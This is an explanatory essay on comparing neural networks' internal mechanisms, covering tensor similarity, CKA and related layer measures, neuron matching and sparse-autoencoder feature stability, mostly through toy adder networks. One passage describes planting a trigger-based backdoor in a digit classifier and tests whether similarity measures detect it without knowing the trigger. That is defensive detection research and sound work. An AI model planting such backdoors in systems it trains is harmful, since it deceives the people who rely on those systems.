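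For deep networks, a score of 1 still shows that the two functions are proportional, but a low score does not show that they differ. Each added bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, and the full tensor soon becomes too large to write out. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore work through the network one layer at a time, symmetrising each layer separately. This can miss functions that are equal. For example, one network might compute x² and y² and then multiply them, while another computes x × y and then squares it. Both output x²y², but the layer-by-layer calculation gives a score of 0 because neither x² nor y² overlaps with x × y in the first layer.

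### Experiments with tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure mainly by comparing *checkpoints*, saved copies of a network from different points in training. They first trained a network with one bilinear layer to recognise digits in SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. The network learned the digits 0 to 4 first, then 5 to 9 one at a time. They continued training on all ten digits as a control, removed 9 from the data to make the network forget it, and then put 9 back. Tensor similarity separated the stages with 9 from those without. The part of the tensor responsible for the output "9" was similar before the network learned the digit and after it forgot it, and close to unrelated in the other stages. Cosine similarity of the weights and a comparison of the output activations gave much weaker signals.

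This test compares a network with earlier versions of itself, which is easier than comparing networks that trained separately. One variation used a second network with a different random seed. It subtracted that network's tensor before learning 9 from its tensor afterwards, and compared the difference with the first network's checkpoints. The similarity fell when the first network forgot 9 and recovered when the network relearned 9. This is modest evidence that the measure can detect the same change of function in two independently trained networks.

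In another experiment, they added a *backdoor*, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. A tenth of the training images carried a small black diamond in one corner and the label "9". The network learned to answer "9" to 96% of images with the diamond, while its test accuracy on clean images stayed at 81%. The table shows how clearly each measure separated the checkpoints before the backdoor from those after it. Each value in it is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

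| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs works best but requires already knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detects a change without that knowledge, though less clearly, and the 0.43 depends on looking at the right output.

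They also trained a bilinear layer to add numbers modulo 113, using 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised those pairs almost at once and only later began to answer the remaining pairs correctly. Tensor similarity divided training into an initial, a memorising and a final phase, and showed that the network kept changing after its answers to the unseen pairs had become perfect, which a test of accuracy would have missed.

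The largest test used a language model with two layers of bilinear attention and 2.9 million weights, trained on about 3.9 billion tokens. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed several phases with sharp transitions between them, while the other measures separated only the earliest from the rest. The experiment did not establish what changed in the model at each transition.

Applying the measure to a language model requires modifying the architecture, because standard attention layers and non-linear functions are not polynomials. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Logan Riggs, who also worked on tensor similarity, trained four language models of about 500 million weights to see how the change affects performance. The bilinear version needed about 4% more training data to reach the same performance. Riggs's estimate, which allows for differences in speed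 and number of weights, ranges from 15% worse to 10% better than the standard design. Smaller bilinear models did much worse by comparison, and nobody has shown how the performance difference changes at the scale of leading models.

### Equal functions and "identical internal logic"

When the measure proposed by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues is applied to whole networks, a score of 1 establishes that they compute the same function, up to a positive factor, but not that they use the same mechanism. Describing the measure as verifying whether two sub-networks execute "identical internal logic" is therefore too strong. P, Q and R have no non-linear functions, so they are polynomials of degree one and the measure applies to them. Multiplying out the weights gives the coefficients (1, 1, 1) for each network, and every pair scores 1. P also scores 1 when paired with the network that starts by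 adding the first and last numbers. The first step of the calculation discards the partial sums that distinguish P from Q.

A defender of the wording could reply that it refers to sub-networks, and that we can compare two networks part by part. If every part of one computes the same function as the corresponding part of the other, and the parts connect in the same way, the networks share a mechanism at that level of detail. To make this comparison, we have to choose where to divide each network, which parts correspond, and which axes to use for the layers in between. The choice of axes matters because rotating a middle layer and undoing the rotation in the next layer changes the tensor of each part without changing the tensor of the whole network.

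For P, Q and R, we can take the weights into the middle layer as one part and calculate the scores.

| Pair | Whole networks | First parts, as they stand | First parts, after the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and R | 1 | 0.24 | 1 |
| P and Q | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

P looks more like Q than like R until we allow a rotation, which makes P match R perfectly but not Q. The comparison can therefore distinguish mechanisms, but only once we have chosen which transformations to permit. We must also undo the same rotation in the second part, because otherwise the maps we use to match the two parts could be inconsistent with each other.

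Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that some features of their networks fix the axes, including the entry-by-entry multiplication and the running total to which each layer adds its output. Fixed axes help when comparing parts of one network or checkpoints from one training run, but they help less with networks trained from different random starts, which can end up with different axes, as McCann's rotated language models did.

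Part-by-part comparison is also possible in standard networks, within limits. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study the simpler networks that researchers substitute for parts of a language model to make its features readable. They calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the difference between a part and its substitute over a whole region of activity, built from versions of a sentence with synonyms swapped in. In an early layer of GPT-2, they proved that one kind of substitute typically stays within 1 of the original in every activation. This limit is about as large as the changes the synonyms caused in GPT-2 itself. The match was worse in later layers, and the method does not yet scale to a whole language model. Unlike comparisons between independently trained networks, it requires no alignment of axes, because the part and its substitute read from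 and write to the same layers.

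## Comparing whole layers with representational similarity measures

P and Q give the same answers but hold different partial sums, so comparing their middle layers should tell them apart. A *representational similarity measure* reduces this comparison to a single score. We run both networks on the same fixed set of inputs, record the activations of one layer in each, and compute the score from the two records. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists more than thirty such measures. They differ largely in which transformations of the activations leave the score unchanged, so choosing a measure also means choosing which transformations to permit.

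### Five common measures

We can write one layer's activations as a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and the other layer's as a table Y. Most measures first *centre* the tables by subtracting each unit's average activation from its column.

*Linear regression* measures how much of one layer's variation the best linear formula can recover from the other layer. This test gave P and Q a score of 67%. The score can depend on which layer is used to predict the other, because a layer that holds more information may predict one that holds less, but not the reverse.

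*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds the weighted combination of units in X and the weighted combination of units in Y that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations.

*Procrustes distance* allows only rotations, including flips. It turns X until it lies as close as possible to Y and measures the gap that remains:

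d(X, Y) = min ‖XG − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗)

The minimum is over all rotations G. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X. Each entry of XᵀY corresponds to a pair of units, one from each layer, and is the sum over all inputs of the product of their activations. ‖XᵀY‖∗ is the sum of that matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions.

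*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which is common in neuroscience, compares two layers without matching their units. For each layer, it measures how much the response differs between the two inputs in every pair. It then correlates the two layers' lists of differences.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) also compares how two layers relate the inputs to each other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. Its linear version has a simple formula:

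CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

When the tables are centred, the numerator sums the squared covariances between every unit of X and every unit of Y. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

| Measure | Ignores reordering and rotating units? | Ignores rescaling the whole layer? | Ignores adding a constant to a unit? | Ignores any reversible linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
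| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear regression | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in the predicting layer |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Only if we equalise the layers' sizes first | Only if we centre first | No |

The RSA row depends on how we measure differences between inputs. Many researchers use one minus the correlation across units, and a rotation can change that value. For layers of two units, such as those of P, Q and R, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, so this measure would be almost useless.

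Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore every reversible linear map (the last column). Klabunde and colleagues report that Raghu and colleagues argue it should, because the next layer can undo such a map without changing what the network does. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to these maps, and that networks trained from different random starts tend to agree on which directions vary most. For a claim about mechanism, the first argument seems more relevant, since the second is mainly about how networks learn. But Kornblith and colleagues also prove that a measure that ignores all reversible linear maps generally can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs.

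### Scores for P, Q and R

Suppose that a, b and c are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. To calculate the linear CKA of P and Q, we need the covariances between their middle units:

| | Q's first unit, a | Q's second unit, b + c |
|---|---|---|
| P's first unit, a + b | 1 | 1 |
| P's second unit, c | 0 | 1 |

The squares add up to 3. P's units have variances 2 and 1 and no covariance, so P's term in the denominator is √(2² + 1²) = √5. Q's term is also √5, so the score is 3/(√5 × √5) = 3/5. P and R score 1 because R's middle layer is a rotation of P's.

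We can also compare P with a version of itself that has eleven copies of the second middle unit, each with one-eleventh of the original outgoing weight. This network still computes a + b and then adds c.

| Measure | P and R | P and Q | P and the version with copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| CCA | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| RSA with squared distances | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
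| Procrustes distance per input | 0 | 1.24 | 2.32 |

(The RSA scores assume that the inputs follow a bell curve. For Procrustes, a smaller number means a closer match.)

CKA and RSA give the duplicated version of P exactly the same score as Q. The copies make c account for more of the layer's variation, which both measures count as a difference in representation. The change in variation doesn't affect regression or CCA scores.

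CCA also shows why P and Q score so high. The first correlation is 1 because both layers contain the total a + b + c along some direction, but the second is only 0.5. The network that starts by adding a and c also contains the total, and it scores the same with P as Q does on every measure. For these networks, 0.60 is therefore the score of a pair that shares only the total.

The choice of inputs matters here too: if a, b and c were always equal, P and Q would have a CKA of 1.

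Two networks can also get a perfect score at a layer before their computations diverge. If we add an earlier layer to both P and Q that holds a, b and c, the CKA between the two added layers is 1, because CKA compares only what is available in a layer. P still goes on to add a and b, while Q adds b and c.

### What the scores track in trained networks

As a sanity check of similarity measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image-recognition networks of the same design from different random starts. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which they argued should be the one in the same position. Linear CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, regression 45.4%, and CCA and its variants between 1.4% and 15.1%. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where every measure did reasonably well and one version of CCA was among the best.

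The check assumes that layers in the same position do the same job. CKA would fail it on P and Q, because P's middle layer scores 0.60 with Q's middle layer but 0.77 with the earlier layer that holds a, b and c, and 0.75 with the output. This failure would fairly reflect how the networks differ. CKA's success on the image networks is therefore evidence about CKA, and also evidence that those networks' layers resemble each other more at the same depth than at different depths.

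Later work found several factors that affect the scores without necessarily reflecting a different computation. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) list unequal scaling of units, duplicate units, redundant features and biased sampling of units, all of which affect both CKA and RSA. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports experiments on small networks trained to output two features of varying difficulty. Ideally, networks trained on the same two features would have the highest RSA scores, followed by those with one feature in common. The actual scores departed substantially from this pattern, because some features dominate a representation even when the network has to output both.

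*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a broader test that compares 24 measures on image, language and graph networks. Two of its six tests check whether similarity falls as networks' accuracy or predictions diverge. The other four use layers or networks that should differ by design. No measure did best throughout. Linear CKA, for example, ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Scaling the layers to the same size before calculating a Procrustes distance substantially changed what the distance detected.

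The benchmark's closest test of mechanism uses shortcuts, which are features added to the training data that reveal the correct label. The shortcut was more reliable for some groups of networks than for others. A measure scores 1 if it rates every pair of networks from the same group as more similar than every pair from different groups. On one image network design, CKA, RSA and Procrustes all scored 1. On BERT language models trained to judge film reviews, they scored between 0.38 and 0.47, and the best of the 24 measures scored 0.64. A measure can therefore detect reliance on different features in one setting and largely miss it in another. These tests used only the last hidden layer, and Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what each network learns.

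In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) instead judged each measure by how well it separated 35 image networks into families with different architectures or training methods. RSA and linear CKA did best, with average scores within and between families that differed by 3.95 and 3.91 times the typical spread. Linear regression separated the families less well. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that CKA and a variant of CCA grouped recurrent networks (which process a sequence one step at a time) by architecture on each of three tasks.

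A measure that separates architectures is useful for classifying networks, but the separation can be a drawback when we want to know whether different architectures share a mechanism. For example, a measure that responds to duplicate units may separate two architectures only because one has more duplicates. Wu and colleagues would count this separation as a success, while on Yamins and Nayebi's account it could be irrelevant to the task.

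### How representation and function come apart

P, Q and R are *two-layer linear networks*. Each multiplies the input by a table of weights, W₁, to get the middle layer, then multiplies the middle layer by a second table, W₂, to get the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe) describes every pair of tables that fits a given set of training data as well as possible.

We can apply any invertible linear map M to the middle layer without changing the output, by replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹. The middle layer can vary even more when the inputs contain information that the task doesn't need, because it can carry that information in almost any form, provided the output ignores it or cancels it. To illustrate this, Braun and colleagues chose a solution whose middle-layer activations form an elephant when plotted as points.

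Networks can also compute different functions from the same representation. If P's output subtracted the second middle unit instead of adding it, P would compute a + b − c. Its middle layer would be unchanged, so it would still score as a perfect match with the original on every measure.

Braun and colleagues sort the solutions by what each one minimises besides the training error. In the table, the size of a set of numbers is the sum of their squares.

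| Type of solution | Also minimises | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the middle layer's activations plus size of W₂ | Unique up to a rotation |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Unique up to a rotation |

In simulations, networks moved at random from one solution to another. RSA scores involving least-squares solutions fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks that computed the same function. Scores between solutions of the last two types stayed constant, though they were below 1 when the types differed. Linear regression scores depended more on the types of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function.

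Braun and colleagues examined three pressures that might explain why trained networks so often have similar representations. In their setting, good performance on new data does not restrict the middle layer. Neither does robustness to input noise, because the added error depends only on the overall map W₂W₁, not on the individual matrices. Robustness to weight noise does restrict it. Noise in W₂ adds more error when the middle layer's activations are large, and noise in W₁ adds more error when W₂ is large. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimize the total added error.

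In each of the three adders, the middle layer's variances add up to 3 and the squares of the output weights add up to 2, for a total of 5. The lowest possible total is 2√3, or about 3.46, which a network reaches when its middle layer contains only a multiple of a + b + c. Selecting for robustness would therefore make the representations in P, Q and R converge by removing the partial sums that distinguish P from Q, which a linear network doesn't need. All three would then use a method that neither P nor Q started with.

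Some of these results extend to non-linear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its middle-layer activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer on any training image. They also altered networks using three of the weight symmetries described earlier (rescaled, duplicate and idle units). Noise in the weights harmed the altered networks more than the originals, but it did less harm to those with duplicate units because it partly averaged out.

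Their analysis shows which solutions exist, not which ones training finds. Training may favour solutions with small weights, which would make representations more alike. Yamins and Nayebi argue that a hard enough task forces networks to converge. They prove that if two networks' late layers match up to a linear map, and no earlier layer contains redundant units, the earlier layers must match too, apart from exceptional settings of the weights. This holds because each ReLU unit puts a bend in the function passed to the next layer, and a linear map can't remove the bend.

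The two results are compatible because the theorem excludes the idle and duplicate units that Braun and colleagues added, and it doesn't apply to P, Q and R, which have no non-linear function. How relevant the theorem is to real networks depends on how close they are to having no redundant units, a question Yamins and Nayebi leave for future work.

### Two meanings of "functional similarity"

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, conclude that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. Braun and colleagues would agree that it isn't necessary, since networks with the same function can have different representations. But the claim that it is sufficient seems to contradict their finding that networks with the same representation can have different functions.

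Most of this conflict comes from the word "functional". For Braun and colleagues, a network's function is its whole map from input to output, including the final weights. Almudévar and Ortega compare only the layers. They call two layers Z₁ and Z₂ functionally similar for a task if, once we know the activations in one, the other tells us nothing more about the correct answer Y:

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0

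Here I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) is the information that Z₂ adds about Y once Z₁ is known. The definition is based on what an ideal decoder could extract from each layer, regardless of how the network uses that layer. Representational similarity is the same condition with the input in place of the correct answer, Y. If two layers carry the same information about the input, they carry the same information about anything we can calculate from it, so the sufficiency of representational similarity follows from the definitions.

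| Pair | Same map from input to output | Same information about the total | Same information about the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and R | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| P and Q | Yes | Yes | No |
| P and the version that computes a + b − c | No | Yes | Yes |

Braun and colleagues use "functional similarity" to mean the first column, and Almudévar and Ortega use it to mean the second. The last row explains the apparent contradiction. P and Q count as functionally similar in both senses, so neither sense is enough to establish a shared mechanism.

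Information alone is a loose standard, because a + b counts as present even if extracting it requires a very complicated formula. Almudévar and Ortega therefore measure *usable information*, which is what can be extracted with a stated family of maps, such as rotations or linear maps. They find the best map in the family from each layer to the other, and their representational score is the lower of the two shares of variation recovered. With linear maps, this is the regression score from the table for P, Q and R. A larger family can only raise the score, so two layers may look different when we allow only rotations and identical when we allow any linear map.

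The experiments covered 58 image-recognition networks and 12,459 pairs of layers. In the fully connected networks, CKA and RSA closely tracked the score for rotation with rescaling (R² of 0.94 and 0.91). Model stitching feeds the output of one network's layer into another network through a learned map. When the representational score was close to 1, stitching almost always preserved more than 95% of the accuracy, but it often worked at low scores too. The experiments compared only networks of the same broad type and did not include transformers.

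Only a perfect match guarantees sufficiency. Suppose we multiply P's first middle unit by ten, divide its outgoing weight by ten, and compare this network with a copy that lacks the second middle unit. The copy's middle layer accounts for 99.5% of the variation in the complete one, and their linear CKA is above 0.9999. But the copy has no information about c, so no reader can recover more than two-thirds of the variation in the total. CKA stays high because it gives more weight to directions with more variance, and the missing direction has little variance even though it strongly affects the output.

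In *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) derive an upper bound on the extra error from stitching, using a close relative of CKA. The bound assumes a limit on how sharply the later layers respond to changes in their input. This kind of assumption matters in the example because the output weight on c is ten times the weight on the other unit.

### Screening and ruling out matches

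These measures take little enough computation that researchers can compare every layer of one network with every layer of another, which helps them decide where to look more closely. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) reports such a comparison for 24 language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The researchers ran 2,048 texts through each model. For each layer, they found every text's ten nearest neighbours, which are the texts whose activations in that layer were most similar to its own. They then counted how many of these neighbours two layers had in common.

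For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours. Two random lists would share about 0.05 neighbours on average. Llama layer 30 shared none with Llama layer 10, but six with Gemma layer 40. Across all pairs of models, layers at similar relative depths tended to agree most.

A researcher can use this to choose which layers to compare in more detail, but not to learn what they compute. Many of the shared neighbours in the first example ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so both layers may just have been responding to that. Wolfram and Schein do not claim that their measure is the correct one. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) shows that a single outlying input can become a neighbour of a large share of the others and bring a nearest-neighbour score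 close to zero.

Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to screen the layers of a very deep image network and found that more than half closely resembled the last one, which suggested that they were adding little. They followed this up by training a simple classifier on each layer, and accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

A low score can also rule out a match, but only for the maps that the measure allows. A linear CKA of 0.60 shows that no rotation and rescaling turns P's middle layer into Q's. It doesn't rule out other linear maps, since the version of P with eleven copies also scores 0.60 even though a linear map matches it perfectly. The regression score of 67% rules out every linear map between P and Q, including rotations and reorderings. Ruling out non-linear maps requires the earlier argument that P has already merged a and b, while Q keeps them separate.

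When layers are large, we should fit the map on some inputs and score it on others, as Wu and colleagues do. Otherwise, a layer with as many units as there are inputs can appear to predict anything.

Even a valid negative result applies to the whole layer, including parts the output may not use. If we remove R's idle second unit, R still adds correctly, but its middle layer recovers only 56% of the variation in P's. This rules out a linear match between the layers. Whether it also rules out a shared mechanism depends on whether the partial sum a + b is part of the mechanism or just information that P's middle layer happens to contain.

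## Matching individual neurons and learned features

We can't tell from a score for a whole layer which parts of one network correspond to which parts of another. To claim that a particular quantity in P, such as a + b, has a counterpart in another network, we have to find the unit or feature that carries it. Matching units one by one is a stricter test than comparing layers up to a rotation, but it can also give misleading results.

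### Pairing units by their activity

Li and colleagues ran their four image-recognition networks on the same images and recorded every unit's activations. For each layer, they calculated the correlation between every unit of one network and every unit of another. Multiplying a unit's activations by a positive constant does not change these correlations.

They then paired units in two ways. *Semi-matching* pairs each unit with the most strongly correlated unit in the other network, so several units can share a partner. *One-to-one matching* gives every unit its own partner and maximizes the total correlation. This is an *assignment problem*, which standard methods such as the Hungarian algorithm solve without trying every pairing.

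The two methods mostly agreed on units with a close counterpart. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units for faces where another uses five, which would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

In the first layer, 17% of one network's units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 92% in the fourth layer and fell to 75% in the fifth. But the information in an unmatched unit may still be spread over several units of the other network. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Sums of about five units gave reasonable predictions in the first layer, as did sums of two or three units in the second. In deeper layers the predictions were poor even without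 the penalty, either because the networks had learned different features or because the fitting had failed.

One-to-one matching also requires layers of equal width. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, remove this restriction by letting a unit divide its match among several partners. If the layers have M and N units, each unit of the first has a weight of 1/M to give away, and each unit of the second must receive 1/N. The score is the highest average correlation that any such division achieves:

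s(X, Y) = max Σ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here Pᵢⱼ is the weight that unit i of X gives to unit j of Y. For layers of equal width, the score is the mean correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

Khosla and Williams argue that semi-matching inflates the scores of wide networks. In their example, X and Y are uncorrelated three-unit networks, and Z is a six-unit network that contains counterparts of all their units. Semi-matching gives X and Y a score of 1 with Z but 0 with each other. Soft matching gives each of them 0.5 with Z.

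### Why P matches Q better than R

If a, b and c are again independent with mean 0 and variance 1, P's middle units have the following correlations with those of Q and R.

| | Q: a | Q: b + c | R: (a + b + c)/√2 | R: (a + b − c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: a + b | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| P: c | 0 | 0.71 | 0.58 | −0.58 |

The best pairing of P with Q uses the two correlations of 0.71, so its mean is 0.71. The best pairing of P with R matches a + b to R's second unit and c to its first, for a mean of 0.70. Q therefore scores slightly higher than R, even though Q has different partial sums and R is only a rotated copy of P.

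This can happen because each correlation compares only one unit with one other unit. P's units overlap with Q's because each pair has one input number in common. R's layer contains all the information in P's, but each of its units mixes all three numbers, and reordering the units can't separate them.

| Score | P and Q | P and R | P and the network with a + c and b | P and its version with eleven copies of c |
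|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 | Undefined |
| Semi-matching, starting from P's units | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Semi-matching, starting from the other network's units | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Soft matching | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Predicting each of P's units from all of the other's | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 | 1 |

The null comparison, in the third column of scores, also gets 0.71, so neither Q's score nor R's is evidence of a match. Semi-matching ranks R higher if we start from R's units, but only because both units are matched to a + b and neither is matched to c. Soft matching gives the last network a lower score for repeating a unit, which semi-matching ignores. Only the measure in the last row ranks the networks as we would want, because it allows a weighted sum of units and so no longer requires the other network to have a single unit for each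 quantity.

### When single units are meaningful

Many trained networks apply a non-linear function to each unit separately, which singles out particular axes that researchers call *privileged*. Nothing in P, Q or R does this.

Khosla and Williams tested whether separately trained image networks learn similar axes. They rotated one network's layer in small steps towards a random orientation and recorded its soft matching score with another network at each step. The score fell steadily for networks with different random starts, different designs and different training images. Rotation should not have changed the score if the axes were arbitrary. With the rotated layers as the null comparison, the result shows that the original axes agree better than chance, but not that most units have a close counterpart.

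The result is different for a transformer's running total, to which each layer adds its output. No unit-by-unit non-linear function acts on this total directly. In McCann's post *Features of SAEs are universal*, the rotations between the nine Pythia-70m models were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. The best reordering of units was only about 7% closer to the fitted rotation than leaving the units in place, no better than for a random rotation. Matching single units is therefore reasonable just after a function such as ReLU, but it would probably miss real agreement in the running total.

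### Features from sparse autoencoders

When single units are not the natural parts of a layer, researchers often look for features along other directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns such features from a layer's activations, h. It calculates how strongly each feature is active and then rebuilds h from the active features:

zₖ = max(0, wₖ · h + βₖ)

ĥ = b + Σ zₖdₖ

The *encoder vector* wₖ and the threshold term βₖ determine when feature k fires. The *decoder direction* dₖ is what the feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ, and b is a constant. Training makes ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping most features at zero on any one input. The set of features is called a *dictionary*, and it often has many times more features than there are units.

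The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so comparing two dictionaries is another assignment problem. For two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same network, the usual similarity measure is the cosine between decoder directions. For SAEs trained on different networks, this cosine is meaningful only after we align the networks' axes.

### Two dictionaries for one network

Before using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to compare networks, we need to know how closely the features of two SAEs trained on the same network match. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order but different random seeds. They matched the features once by encoder vector and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with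 the same feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of about 32,000 features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

This instability limits what feature matching can show. If the same procedure found 42% of features shared between two different networks, we could not conclude that the networks differ, because SAEs trained on the same network share no more than that. A match rate between networks therefore needs a same-network rate for comparison, measured with SAEs of the same type, size and training time. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs agreed less and that longer training increased agreement. They also found that TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each input, agreed less than SAEs that penalize activity.

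Part of the instability may come from an arbitrary choice of axes. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and looked for each feature's counterpart in the other runs, again requiring a cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Features in the second group rarely had individual counterparts, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. P and R are related in the same way, since their units span the same plane along different axes.

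Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The features in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time, while the others almost always reappeared. They do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause, but the result is a good reason to compare groups of features before declaring any single feature absent. Removing the unstable features also harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, so a count of matched features may understate how much of the useful signal two dictionaries share.

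Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues want researchers to report consistency between runs as a standard measure of an SAE's quality. That measure would be at least as useful for comparing networks as the SAE's reconstruction error.

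### Thresholds and nulls

Studies that use the same threshold can still apply different criteria. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) defines two criteria with a threshold of 0.7. A feature is "paired" if any decoder direction in the other dictionary has an absolute cosine above 0.7 with it. It is "shared" only if the encoder and decoder matchings also agree and both cosines exceed 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues' rule is close to the first and Paulo and Belrose's to the second, so their percentages are not comparable. Taking the absolute value also lets a direction match its exact opposite, although adding one to a layer's activations would shift them the opposite way from adding the other.

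How far 0.7 lies above chance depends on the size of the layer and the dictionary. With 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest one to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.14 with it. In 64 dimensions, the figure is about 0.47. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve differential equations, therefore compares its average matched cosine with that of two random dictionaries of the same size. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, with limited training, SAEs could appear to have converged by their reconstruction error while the similarity of their decoder directions was within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries.

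Random directions are a weak baseline because activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and any dictionary trained on them will reflect that. Gerasimov and colleagues used a stricter baseline, training the same SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features was far lower than in the trained model across a wide range of thresholds, so the SAE method alone does not explain the trained model's stability. The difference did not show in automatically written descriptions of the features, since those from the random model could also score well. Similar, plausible descriptions are therefore weak evidence that two features match.

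### Features in two different networks

McCann's post reports average decoder cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 between separately trained Pythia-70m models, even though one model's dictionary failed on another's activations until McCann rotated the activations. These results are hard to reconcile, because random rotations in 512 dimensions should leave almost no high cosines. Perhaps the SAEs started from the same random weights and stayed partly similar. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about earlier work that matched features across layers of Gemma 2, after learning that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed. Until someone rules out shared initialization, high cosines between networks with unaligned axes are poor evidence of shared features.

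A *crosscoder* avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for both networks, as *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) notes. Each feature has a single activation, computed from both networks' layers, and a separate decoder direction for each network. A feature counts as shared if both directions are sizeable, and as specific to one network if the other network's direction is close to zero.

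Tying them can create agreement that neither network has on its own. A crosscoder for P and Q could learn the features a, b and c, with these directions:

| Feature | Direction in P | Direction in Q |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| b | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| c | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

These features reconstruct both middle layers exactly, and each has directions of equal size in the two networks, so all three would count as shared. But P's middle layer can't separate a from b. The crosscoder can separate them only because it also reads Q. We can check for this problem by trying to recover each feature from one network alone.

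*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) uses such a method, called RSVC. It takes patches of images that one network assigns to a single class and splits that network's activations on them into ten *concepts*, each a direction with a strength for every patch. It then predicts those strengths from the other network's activations, using a weighted sum with few non-zero weights, and correlates the predictions with the actual strengths. Each comparison needs only one dictionary, so instability in a second one can't lower the score, though the results still depend on which concepts the first contains. RSVC also tolerates rotations, like the measure in the last row of the table of scores for P, Q and R.

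Kondapaneni and colleagues predict each network's concepts from its own activations as well as from another network's. Predictions from the network's own activations score clearly higher and provide an empirical ceiling for the comparison.

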